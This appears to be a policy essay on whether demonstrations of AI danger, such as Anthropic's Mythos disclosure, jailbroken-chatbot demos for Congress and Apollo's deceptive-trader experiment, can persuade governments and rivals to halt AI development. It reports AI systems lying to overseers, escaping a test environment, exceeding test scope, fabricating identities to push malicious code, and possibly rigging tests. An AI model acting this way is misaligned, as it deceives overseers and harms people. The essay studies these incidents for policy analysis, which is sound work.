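Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, after months of meetings about what the technology could do. *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reports that he had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had learned that three seconds of a person's voice are enough to fake a whole conversation. "He was as impressed and alarmed as anyone," said Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff. The order used the Defense Production Act, which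 gives presidents some power over private industry, to make leading developers share their safety test results with the government.

White House officials also heard about biological weapons. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes a briefing by Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector. He brought a small box of test tubes containing ingredients that could start a pandemic if someone assembled them correctly, and a chatbot had given him the recipe. CSET noted that in the sections on testing, reporting and federal data, the order's drafters had singled out models that could help people make biological weapons. AlterNet reported that Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, later said the administration had been "very alert" to the problem.

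So the order did roughly what someone giving a briefing like Casagrande's would have wanted. This is only weak evidence that the briefings mattered, because nobody can separate their effect from that of other influences on Biden. AI companies had been giving the same warning, and one weekend at Camp David he watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Reed, who watched it with him, said the president came away with plenty more to worry about.

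Donald Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, and the White House team that worked on biological threats then shrank. At times nobody there worked solely on biosecurity, three former officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In a democracy, the officials persuaded by a demonstration eventually leave office. Their successors can cancel an executive order with a signature, so a halt that relied on one would be just as easy to reverse.

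### The lying trader at Bletchley Park

Two days after Biden signed the order, Britain opened the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Members of the British government's AI taskforce showed delegates an experiment by Apollo Research, a safety organization. GPT-4 played a trader at a struggling, fictitious investment firm. The firm's employees gave it an inside tip about a merger and told it that trading on such tips was illegal. It made the trade anyway, and when they asked, it denied using the tip. Apollo Research's *Our research on strategic deception presented at the UK’s AI Safety Summit* (2023) warned that humans could lose control of more capable AIs that deceive their overseers. Apollo wanted better tests to keep developers from building or deploying models that could cheat on safety evaluations.

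This was the right kind of evidence for anyone who wants a ban, since the AI had deceived the people it worked for, but it was modest. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, said in the BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers* that his team had needed to look for a scenario in which the model would lie, and that the lie was "more of an accident" than a plot. He did not think models at the time could deceive anyone in a way that mattered, though he thought the step to ones that could was not very big.

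At the summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI safety. Eleven countries and the leading AI companies also agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations, according to UK AISI, the British government's AI testing body. Diplomats usually settle such texts before delegations arrive, and the taskforce that presented the experiment already existed, so the demonstration most likely illustrated a policy Britain had already chosen.

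### Shocked legislators

American legislators have done the least in response to demonstrations of AI danger, despite having seen the most. On February 24, 2025, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, brought research teams from 14 universities to a House office building. Congressional staffers and Representative Bill Foster tried out AI tools that designed new viruses, faked voices and misrepresented drones' locations. In *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* (2025), the center said it was confident that the exhibition would help motivate Congress to pass a law against unreliable AI. Congress passed the Take It Down Act that spring, but that law covers intimate images published without consent, which had already harmed many people. Foster now leads an effort to set up a House committee on AI with the power to issue subpoenas. He may well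 have wanted one before the exhibition, since members who attend such events are probably already worried about AI.

CivAI, a nonprofit that two software engineers founded after ChatGPT came out, makes its demonstrations personal. In Sacramento in May 2025, it cloned the face and voice of Josh Lowenthal, a California legislator who had agreed to take part. Lowenthal told Pluribus News that the demonstration was "a wake-up call for policymakers" (*AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*). An Arizona election security official who used CivAI's material said the approach works because "if I make a deepfake of you, that changes you."

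By January 2026, CivAI had also given about two dozen private demonstrations in Washington to lawmakers' offices, congressional committees and national security officials. This time the app got older commercial models to produce what looked like detailed instructions for making biological weapons. In TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington*, a CivAI founder said senior staff at one congressional office were shocked because an AI company's lobbyists had told them two weeks earlier that guardrails prevented such output.

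A demonstration is good at settling that kind of dispute, because the staff watched something happen that they had heard could not. But they could not tell whether the instructions would work, so anyone who preferred to do nothing had a respectable reason. CivAI's outside experts called the instructions "by and large correct," Google said it could not verify the research, and one of the two models had fallen below Anthropic's danger threshold in the company's own trials.

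CivAI doesn't recommend particular policies. Its founders say they want to give officials an accurate picture of what AI can do. CivAI says it has given more than 100 briefings since 2023, but none has obviously led to a policy. One of Critch's readers expected this in 2022, arguing that a shock helps most if somebody already has a plan.

The largest demonstrations came from government-funded researchers. On April 22, 2026, NCITE, a counterterrorism research center at the University of Nebraska at Omaha funded by the Department of Homeland Security, let House members type questions into AI models without safeguards. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, asked one how to kidnap a member of Congress. He told Nickel (2026), in *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of ‘jailbroken’ AI*, that it answered in under three seconds. Representative August Pfluger called what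 he saw "very scary" and said that guardrails were needed. Andy Ogles, who chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee, said that Congress was "light years behind."

The committee invited the center back on September 1, with seven laptop stations and a wider audience. One congressional staffer got a plan for a terrorist attack from the chatbot, then finally asked whether to go through with it, and the chatbot said yes. NCITE (2026) quotes another staffer calling this "a real wake-up call," sixteen months after Lowenthal had used almost the same words. Pedro Allende, a senior Homeland Security official, said that "seeing is believing" and that members of Congress had no substitute for typing the question themselves.

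He is probably right that it makes a strong impression, but a horrified legislator could still have no idea what to vote for, because a policy that would meet this danger is unusually hard to write. NCITE counts more than 5,000 models with no guardrails, up from none in 2023. Anyone can download them for free and run them on a personal computer, where law enforcement cannot trace the questions. Even if the government tested every new commercial model before its release, those copies would still be there.

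### The model that Anthropic would not release

The Mythos disclosure of April 7, 2026 is the strongest case for demonstrations. Anthropic's unreleased model had found thousands of serious flaws, nearly all without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company would not make the model generally available. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software would use it to repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic told Platformer (*Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*) that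 it had already briefed senior US officials on what the model could do in attack and defense.

Those officials were about as hard to persuade as any Anthropic could have found. Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety." David Sacks, the White House's AI czar until March, had talked of a "doomer industrial complex." The government had effectively ended safety testing requirements in Trump's first week back in office. It was also in court with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labeled a supply chain risk for refusing to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

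They believed the demonstration anyway. Within about a month, the White House was considering a formal review of new models, and the Commerce Department had agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test theirs. Platformer's columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, attributed the change to Mythos in *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

Mythos probably succeeded where other demonstrations failed because people outside the company could check the danger. A staffer cannot tell whether instructions for a virus would work, but a software company can confirm a flaw in its own product the same day. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that partners had counted more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June. The danger also applied to banks, power grids and the government's own computers, so officials did not have to imagine a new kind of catastrophe. And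 Anthropic had kept an impressive product off the open market, which companies seldom do just for publicity. Someone trying to demonstrate that an AI might escape human control could perhaps withhold a product too, but would have neither of the other advantages.

### The order of June 2

The first attempt at a policy failed. In late May the White House invited AI executives to watch Trump sign an order, then canceled the ceremony after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks lobbied against the order overnight. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Sacks dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted" and that Trump said he didn't want a "blocker" in the way of the American lead over China.

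Trump signed a nearly identical order on June 2, eight weeks after the disclosure. It directed several agencies to design secret tests of hacking ability and left the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and defends military networks, to decide which models were capable enough to be covered. Developers could then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. The draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out mandatory licensing.

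Sacks now approved of the order. He wrote in a post that Jewish World Review quotes that the shorter period was "a game changer" because companies could comply "without delaying new model releases." Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants AI development to pause, thought the order did "almost nothing to protect Americans." They disagreed about its value but more or less agreed that it wouldn't affect the pace of AI.

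A former official had told CyberScoop in May that the Trump White House did not see it as its job to tell companies "don't develop AI that can do X," but that it now needed, for lack of a better word, "guardrails." Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that the federal cybersecurity agency, one of those responsible for the tests, had lost a third of its staff. It was also unclear what would happen if the 30 days ran out while the government still had objections.

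This partly restored the 2023 policy. Biden's order required developers to hand over the results of their own tests, whereas under Trump's order the government does the testing itself, which could reveal more but requires the developer's agreement.

### Two models off the market

Ten days later, on the evening of Friday, June 12, the same government acted much more forcefully. The Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from two models Anthropic had just released. Claude Fable 5 was available to the public with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was available to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

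A kind of demonstration was behind this too. Amazon researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws, and the government learned of their report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, including one from a Chinese company. Anthropic is not neutral here, but it named the models, so others could repeat the comparison.

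If that account is right, the government acted most forcefully when its evidence was weakest. Thousands of confirmed flaws had led only to a voluntary scheme, but all users lost access to two models after a narrow failure that gave attackers nothing new. By June, officials had become afraid of this family of models and had found a legal tool that worked overnight. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon may also have played a part, though allies of the administration denied it.

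The government let selected American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, and both models were available again on July 1. Anthropic had trained a new filter that stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models, along with staff and computing power for testing them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two sides had spent the time ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026). By then OpenAI had limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request.

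Of these episodes, this one came closest to a halt, though not very close. The US government had acted to keep foreigners from using the models, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the same standard, applied to every company, would essentially halt new deployments. But deployment is only the last step. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) observes that restricting models just before release neither controls nor slows frontier development. Nobody stopped training models in June, and by October Anthropic was offering a newer version, Claude Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who passed its checks.

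The episode still matters to anyone who hopes for a ban, because the American government took two leading commercial models off the market in an evening, without a new law. Many people had assumed that no American government, least of all this one, would ever do that.

### How much of this was due to Mythos

At least part of the administration had become interested in testing AI systems independently of Mythos, so Mythos may have caused less than the timing suggests. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* cites two sources on a separate White House plan for the Pentagon to test AI systems before federal, state and local governments used them. One of the sources said that officials had been working on the plan before Mythos appeared.

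That plan covered only AI that governments would use. The June order covers powerful new models whoever the customers are, and no source says it was being prepared before April. The Brennan Center calls Mythos "part of the motivation" for the order, which seems about right. Some officials had probably wanted more testing but could not say so in a government that mocked safety. Mythos gave them an argument for it, and they could draw on existing ideas from the Biden order.

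If Anthropic had kept quiet, Washington would still have run into the problem soon, perhaps through an attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos' abilities within weeks, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, and Chinese developers were trying to catch up. On this view, the disclosure mainly made the reaction earlier and less panicked than it might have been. That was a real benefit for software that had to be repaired first. But to bring about a ban, a demonstration would have to persuade a government to do something it would otherwise never have done, which is a larger achievement.

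### What moved Congress in the autumn

Two events prompted the first serious talk of stronger measures in the autumn, and neither was a planned demonstration. In July a test at OpenAI set off a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Senator Josh Hawley called the test "reckless" and wrote of "AI models going rogue." In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving AI might end in human extinction.

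Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, were soon negotiating a safety bill. LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that people close to the talks said Coxon's resignation was the main motive. The resignation apparently had more effect than two years of alarming demonstrations on Capitol Hill. Sanders planned a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development more broadly. He also arranged a closed briefing for senators by experts, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI told Congress to act and said it would support global standards even if they slowed its models' progress.

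On September 14, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators' draft would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws. A day later, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus and a president still opposed to regulation. By September 29 the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that senators would introduce a bill before the November election.

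The proposals have become stronger since then. Hashim, Irwin and Ford counted three serious bills in early December (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require a license to release any advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues describe as a formal version of what the administration was already doing. The White House had meanwhile told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the year.

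Misuse and hacking led officials to ask who should have access to a model and who should test it. An AI that attacked a real company, and an insider who spoke of extinction, led at least a few of them to ask whether anyone should build the next model. Two events and one autumn are too little evidence for a general rule, and no bill had passed. Still, the pattern matters to anyone planning a demonstration to bring about a halt, because demonstrations of misuse are by far the easiest to stage and mostly strengthen the case for better safeguards.

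### Danger as an advertisement

An AI that can break into every major operating system frightens the people who defend computers and strongly attracts the people who attack them, and many governments employ both. Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws* (2026) reported in April that the Mythos announcement had prompted American intelligence agencies to discuss how such tools might help both friendly and hostile forces. By early May the NSA was testing the model on Microsoft's products to look for flaws. Chatham House later mentioned reports that Anthropic's engineers were helping the agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries.

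The rest of the government also wanted Mythos. One group of officials was removing Anthropic's products from federal agencies because of the Pentagon's label, while another was working out how the agencies could get Mythos. When Anthropic proposed expanding access from about 50 companies to 120, the White House objected, citing security and a worry that Anthropic would not have enough computing power left to serve the government. Anthropic denied that it would run short.

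Anthropic had encouraged this reading. Its announcement warning of severe consequences for economies and public safety also called Mythos another reason for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology." Garbarino drew a similar lesson after Anthropic and OpenAI gave his committee's staff classified briefings on their hacking-capable models in late April. The day after asking a chatbot how to kidnap a congressman, he spoke in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) of using AI for defense and protecting American AI development from adversaries like China.

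In June Anthropic repeated its call for a global pause on AI development, but the administration had no interest in one. Officials had taken the danger seriously, but part of their response was to prevent anyone from limiting their own use of AI. Three days after signing the testing order, Trump directed agencies to end contracts with AI companies that restrict how the government uses their technology.

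## Whether rivals would believe the leading developer

The officials who believed Anthropic about Mythos were American, and their own country had it. A worldwide ban also needs the agreement of governments and companies that are behind in AI. They have good reason to doubt a warning from the leader, because if they stop, the leader stays ahead whether or not AI is dangerous.

In a paper published in May 2026, Anthropic described two possible versions of 2028 and plainly preferred the one in which the United States leads China by 12 to 24 months. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), a response in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, lists the policies Anthropic asked for, including tighter controls on chip exports and less Chinese access to American models. A Chinese official who has read Anthropic's paper may take a warning about the dangers of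 AI as another argument for the same policies.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Signaling theory, a branch of economics, studies how people who know something can convince people who don't when the two sides want different things. A message is cheap talk if it takes no effort or money to send and the listener can't check it. Cheap talk works well between people with the same interests, but it tells the listener little if the speaker would gain by saying the same thing whether or not it was true. A costly signal is an action that wouldn't be worth taking for someone who was bluffing. In the economist Michael Spence's classic example, a university degree can show an employer that an applicant is able, even if the courses taught nothing useful, as long as less able people find a degree too hard to get. Even an expensive signal proves nothing if bluffers can send it just as easily.

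A warning is weaker evidence of danger if the developer giving it would benefit even if it were false. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 20% chance that the next generation of AI will be uncontrollable, and the leading American developer warns them that it will be. They think the developer would give this warning with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.6 if it weren't, since the warning helps the developer either way. In 100 such situations, the danger is real in 20, and the developer warns in 18 of them. It also warns in 48 of the other 80. Only 18 of the 66 warnings are true, so by Bayes' rule the officials' estimate rises from 20% to about 27%.

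Now suppose the officials run a test themselves. It detects a real danger 90% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no danger. Over the same 100 situations, it gives 18 true alarms and 4 false ones, so an alarm raises the officials' belief that the danger is real to about 82%. The test is no better than the leader at detecting a real danger. It is more convincing only because it gives fewer false alarms, so the leader can't become as convincing by warning more often or more loudly.

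A sacrifice by the leading developer can show rivals that it believes its own warning, but not that the warning is correct. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's views on China, accusing the company of an almost religious confidence in opinions it hasn't based on facts. A skeptic could say the same about its views on extinction, and Anthropic couldn't refute that by making a sacrifice.

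### How China received Mythos

Beijing first reacted to Mythos much as the theory predicts. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society describes officials who saw claims about the model's formidable abilities as American hype or a pretext for denying China access.

Chinese technology writers were more willing to believe the claims. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated reactions, found few loud doubters, even though Claude's nicknames in China include "anti-China AI." The writers were more suspicious of Anthropic's motives. One publication for company founders suggested that Anthropic could now collect "protection money" by having Mythos defend whoever paid enough and shared its values. Another commentator thought the decision to withhold the model reflected real caution but was also a show of pricing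 power, since Anthropic planned to charge its partners much more for Mythos than for its previous best model.

According to Lee, official skepticism had turned into concern by the time Trump visited Beijing that spring. Officials worried that American companies might build systems like Mythos, keep them from China and leave Chinese telecom and logistics networks exposed. The fear was reasonable, because Chinese banks, hospitals and energy companies use much of the same open-source software in which Mythos had found flaws. Analysts in China for the consulting firm IDC complained that Anthropic's partners could repair their systems with the model's help, while Chinese security companies had to find the flaws on their own. It isn't certain what changed officials' minds, but the flaws were real, and officials could see that without trusting Anthropic.

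At a closed meeting in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank also pressed Anthropic for access to Mythos, and Anthropic refused. Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which retells a New York Times story, adds that the request alarmed the White House and that US officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved it. Anthropic had good reason to refuse, since the model could break into every major operating system. But Beijing could not tell from the refusal whether the model was too dangerous to share or merely too valuable. Then in June, Washington barred all foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, as anyone who thought the danger was a pretext would have expected. The ban could also benefit China, since Fortune (2026) pointed out that it could push customers toward Chinese models that anyone can download.

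Before Xi Jinping's planned visit to the United States in September, Chinese officials worried that Mythos could be an offensive weapon and questioned why Anthropic denied it to China for normal purposes, according to OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi*, which relays a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* adds that Chinese officials were drafting sanctions against American AI companies in case Washington moved first.

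Chinese companies believed in Mythos too. DeepSeek, which had always relied on its chief executive's fortune, raised $7.4 billion from outsiders. Three people familiar with the chief executive's thinking told Yang, Liu and Osawa of The Information that Mythos had prompted the change. The fundraising is better evidence of belief than anything officials said, because it meant giving up part of the company.

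China believed the leading developer, but took the news to mean that Americans had a powerful weapon. To want a ban for everyone, including itself, China would have to believe that a sufficiently capable AI is dangerous whoever owns it. The Mythos announcement included some evidence of that, because the model had escaped from a restricted test environment and leaked information onto the internet. The reactions that ChinaTalk translated are about hacking, prices and access, and none discusses the escape at length. Paul Triolo, another DigiChina contributor, thinks that Mythos increased concern about loss of control in both Washington and Beijing, so the wider fear may exist as well. But a government that fears only the AI's owner could build a similar model itself instead of seeking a ban.

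### The same suspicion at home

Americans also accuse AI companies of issuing self-serving warnings. One reader of the ChinaTalk article thought Anthropic was "peddling fear" to prepare for going public, and by late October Anthropic had filed to do so. Warning that a product is dangerous makes it sound impressive, and safety rules can be harder on a small competitor than on the company that helped write them.

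That month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to a critic with what amounts to an argument from costly signals. Nathan Calvin, who scrutinizes AI companies on behalf of AI safety, had listed things that fit badly with Anthropic's warnings, including deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a draft bill that would have made it very hard for the federal government to block a model. Amodei responded by listing decisions that had been good for safety and bad for business, such as delaying Mythos, supporting state safety laws when they were unpopular, quarreling with the Pentagon, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agreed that Anthropic had sacrificed a lot, but thought that in several cases other considerations had left it little choice. Amodei acknowledged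 that people could find an ulterior motive for each decision.

An American may see Anthropic's refusal to sell to Chinese companies as a sacrifice that proves the company is serious, while a Chinese official sees a hostile act. The same is true of Anthropic's support for export controls. Amodei once compared selling advanced chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea," according to the Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* (2026). When Anthropic accused Chinese developers of training on Claude's answers, many Chinese outlets called it a thief crying thief, according to ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*.

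The Atlantic Council also found Chinese commentators arguing that American AI companies talk about national security to win market position and favorable rules. Some noted that in February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training whenever its models reached set danger thresholds. Beijing has reasons to make American AI companies look untrustworthy, so this commentary is not neutral evidence of what Chinese officials believe. But Anthropic did drop the promise, and keeping it when doing so hurt the company would have been about as good a signal of trustworthiness as a company can send.

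### Letting the rival check

The most convincing evidence is a test that the rival can repeat. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people who investigate AI companies should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outsiders can form their own views and other companies can run the same tests on their own models. She is writing mainly about companies and scientists, but the same approach would also work between countries. An American developer could publish an experiment in which its AI deceives its operators, and a Chinese laboratory could repeat it on a Chinese model. Neither side would have to hand over a dangerous system, and the Chinese government would learn something about the AI it uses.

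The American developer would have to reveal some of its methods, which is a minor drawback. A more serious problem is that the worst behavior may appear only in models more capable than any the rival has. If the rival then tried to reproduce the result and failed, the failure would look like proof that the American developer had exaggerated.

Existing tests are also much less reliable than the one in the example. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control, and that training may just have taught models to do well on the tests that exist. So nobody knows how often such a test gives a false alarm. If Chinese officials thought the false alarm rate was 30%, an alarm would raise their belief to only about 43%.

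The two countries could also test models together. Their engineers could agree on a test beforehand and watch each other run it, which would address suspicions of rigging. But joint testing would also expose each side to spying by the other. Melanie Hart, a former State Department official, told reporters that China used earlier talks on AI safety mainly to gather information about the United States, and often sent diplomats with no technical training. She would take the Chinese side seriously once it sent technical experts. China has similar grounds for suspicion. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* notes that the NSA was already testing Mythos.

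Triolo suggests that Washington at least consider sharing AI's protection with China for purely defensive uses. It could tell Chinese companies what flaws a model had found in their software and how to fix them, without giving them the model. The companies could confirm every flaw themselves. American intelligence agencies would lose flaws they might have wanted to exploit, and that sacrifice would make the offer a more believable signal. But the flaws would be evidence about hacking, and Beijing would learn little from them about whether anyone can control AI.

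### What an outside evaluator can confirm

A leading developer that won't let a rival inspect its AI can let a third party inspect it and report the findings. The best-developed example is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which compete with one another.

In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's case that, as of July, catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was unlikely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called its risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out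 misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

An outside review like this can establish whether a company's conclusion follows from its evidence, and whether the company says the same thing publicly as it does internally. It also adds to the evaluator's track record. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) had already concluded that an earlier report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. An evaluator that criticizes a company's reasoning and still calls the risk low is not an alarmist. If it later calls the risk high, people should take that warning much more seriously than one from a developer, just as they should trust a positive result more when it comes from a test with few false alarms.

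But the October reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal risk report, and they describe their review as "relatively lightweight." Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, though it cut nothing. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of the report led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers can't see those examples, so they have to trust the reviewers on this point.

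METR's next team had far more access than the previous one but could publish less. Its members worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews with staff, and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, because it might help other developers go faster. That is a fair reason, but it means that the evidence most likely to convince a rival is often what would help it catch up, so the leader will remove that evidence first.

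Withholding evidence also makes the published part less convincing. Suppose the leader runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and shows its rival only an alarming result. Even if there is no danger, there is a 64% chance that at least one test gives a false alarm. A rival that suspects the leader of selecting its evidence this way will raise its estimate of the probability of danger from 20% to only about 28%, hardly more than it would for a bare warning. An evaluator inside the company can help a lot without revealing secrets by stating how many tests the leader ran and how many gave alarming results.

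What METR saw in private was more worrying than what Anthropic had told the public on two points: the weak monitoring and how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was not yet making its research twice as fast, while the private version of its report said it was plausible that AI had already more than doubled the speed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The gap between the private and public accounts counts against the theory that Anthropic exaggerates danger for publicity. It doesn't settle the matter, because a company can gain both by exaggerating the danger of AI in general and by playing down the danger of its own products.

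Some people don't consider METR independent at all. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that it has only about 35 employees, shares a building with staff from AI companies, and accepts free use of the models it evaluates. Anthropic can also end its access at any time. During the eleven weeks, Anthropic offered a job to a member of METR's team, who declined it, and METR disclosed the offer. These are real weaknesses, although METR has published several findings that Anthropic must have disliked. Beijing could object more simply that METR is American.

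An evaluator run by another government is a little more credible. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5's hacking skills, the model went beyond what the test allowed in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. In one case it invented identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. Anthropic did not dispute the count and published its own investigation, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A ban needs this kind of evidence, because the AI did things nobody had asked for and its developer had no commercial reason to admit it. But Britain is a close American ally, and a Chinese institute that found the same behavior in a Chinese model would convince Beijing much more easily.

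### Stopping first

The strongest signal a leading developer could send would be to stop while it is ahead, because stopping would sacrifice very little if its next model would be uncontrollable but a fortune if the warning were a bluff. Suppose Chinese officials put the chance that the danger is real at 20%, and think the leader would stop with probability 0.5 if it is real and 0.05 if it isn't. Seeing the leader stop would raise their estimate to about 71%, provided they thought the leader was in a position to know.

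Developers have so far offered much less than this. Cotra notes that after a series of incidents in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. But Mowshowitz reports that after signing a White House accord on superintelligence, Anthropic said "you can't do safety from second place." Anthropic may be right, but a company that holds this view will not send the signal.

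To convince rivals, a pause also has to put the leader's position at risk. A leader that is nine months ahead can stop for three months at little risk, and its rivals know this. They would also need to see that the leader had stopped. Bot Mutiny recounts that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable, but that Anthropic dropped the check partway through. A pause that nobody can check is no more convincing than a statement. If the pause lasts long enough to convince everyone, the leader may lose its lead to a developer that doesn't believe in the danger.

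### Why a persuasive AI makes this harder

People usually treat a good argument as some evidence for its conclusion, because false claims tend to be harder to defend. But if a superhuman persuader could make an equally convincing case for a true warning and a false one, hearing its case should leave the officials at 20%, even if they find it overwhelming.

An honest AI doesn't do much to help the leading developer convince rivals, because they can't observe its honesty. Leaving persuasion entirely to people may not help either, because the officials they brief can't tell who really wrote the briefing.

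The same doubt applies to tests as well as arguments. An AI that can persuade presidents can probably design a misleading experiment, or pick the most frightening result out of thousands. Suppose the officials run the test with the 5% false alarm rate, but think there is a 30% chance that the leader's AI has rigged it to sound the alarm whatever happens. An alarm then raises their belief to about 41% instead of 82%. Their own experts could look for signs of tampering, but finding none would reassure them only slightly if the AI were much better at hiding it than they were at detecting it.

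A rival is most likely to believe evidence it can produce without the leader's help, such as a program that crashes on the rival's own computers or a Chinese model that lies to its Chinese operators. Any plan that combines demonstration with persuasion therefore has a problem, because the more persuasive an AI is, the less rivals can trust its owner's demonstrations. AI can already out-argue champion debaters, so a developer that wants Beijing to believe its tests should run them soon, before anyone thinks its AI could have faked them.

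## Whether states would stop even if they were convinced

Suppose a Chinese laboratory repeats the leading developer's most alarming experiment on a Chinese model and gets the same result. Beijing and Washington are now both convinced of the danger, but each could still have a good reason to keep building AGI. A government that stops alone gives up what it hoped to gain from AGI and remains exposed to the danger, because the other side's AGI could kill its citizens too.

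### A game with two states

A simple game theory model shows how far believing in the danger would change what states do. Two states each choose whether to halt AGI development or race, without seeing the other's choice. If there is no catastrophe, racing alone is worth 1 and being left behind by a rival is worth 0. If both halt, each gets H, which is between 0 and 1. If either races, there is a probability p of a catastrophe in which each state loses D.

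A state that races alone gets 1 with probability 1 − p and loses D with probability p, so on average it gets 1 − p(1 + D). Neither state gains by breaking a mutual halt if that average is less than H, which is true when p exceeds (1 − H)/(1 + D). If H is 0.6 and D is 3, the threshold is 0.4/4, or 10%.

The table shows what a state can expect on either side of that threshold, assuming each state has an even chance of winning if both race.

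| What happens | Value if p is 5% | Value if p is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| It races and the other halts | 0.80 | 0.20 |
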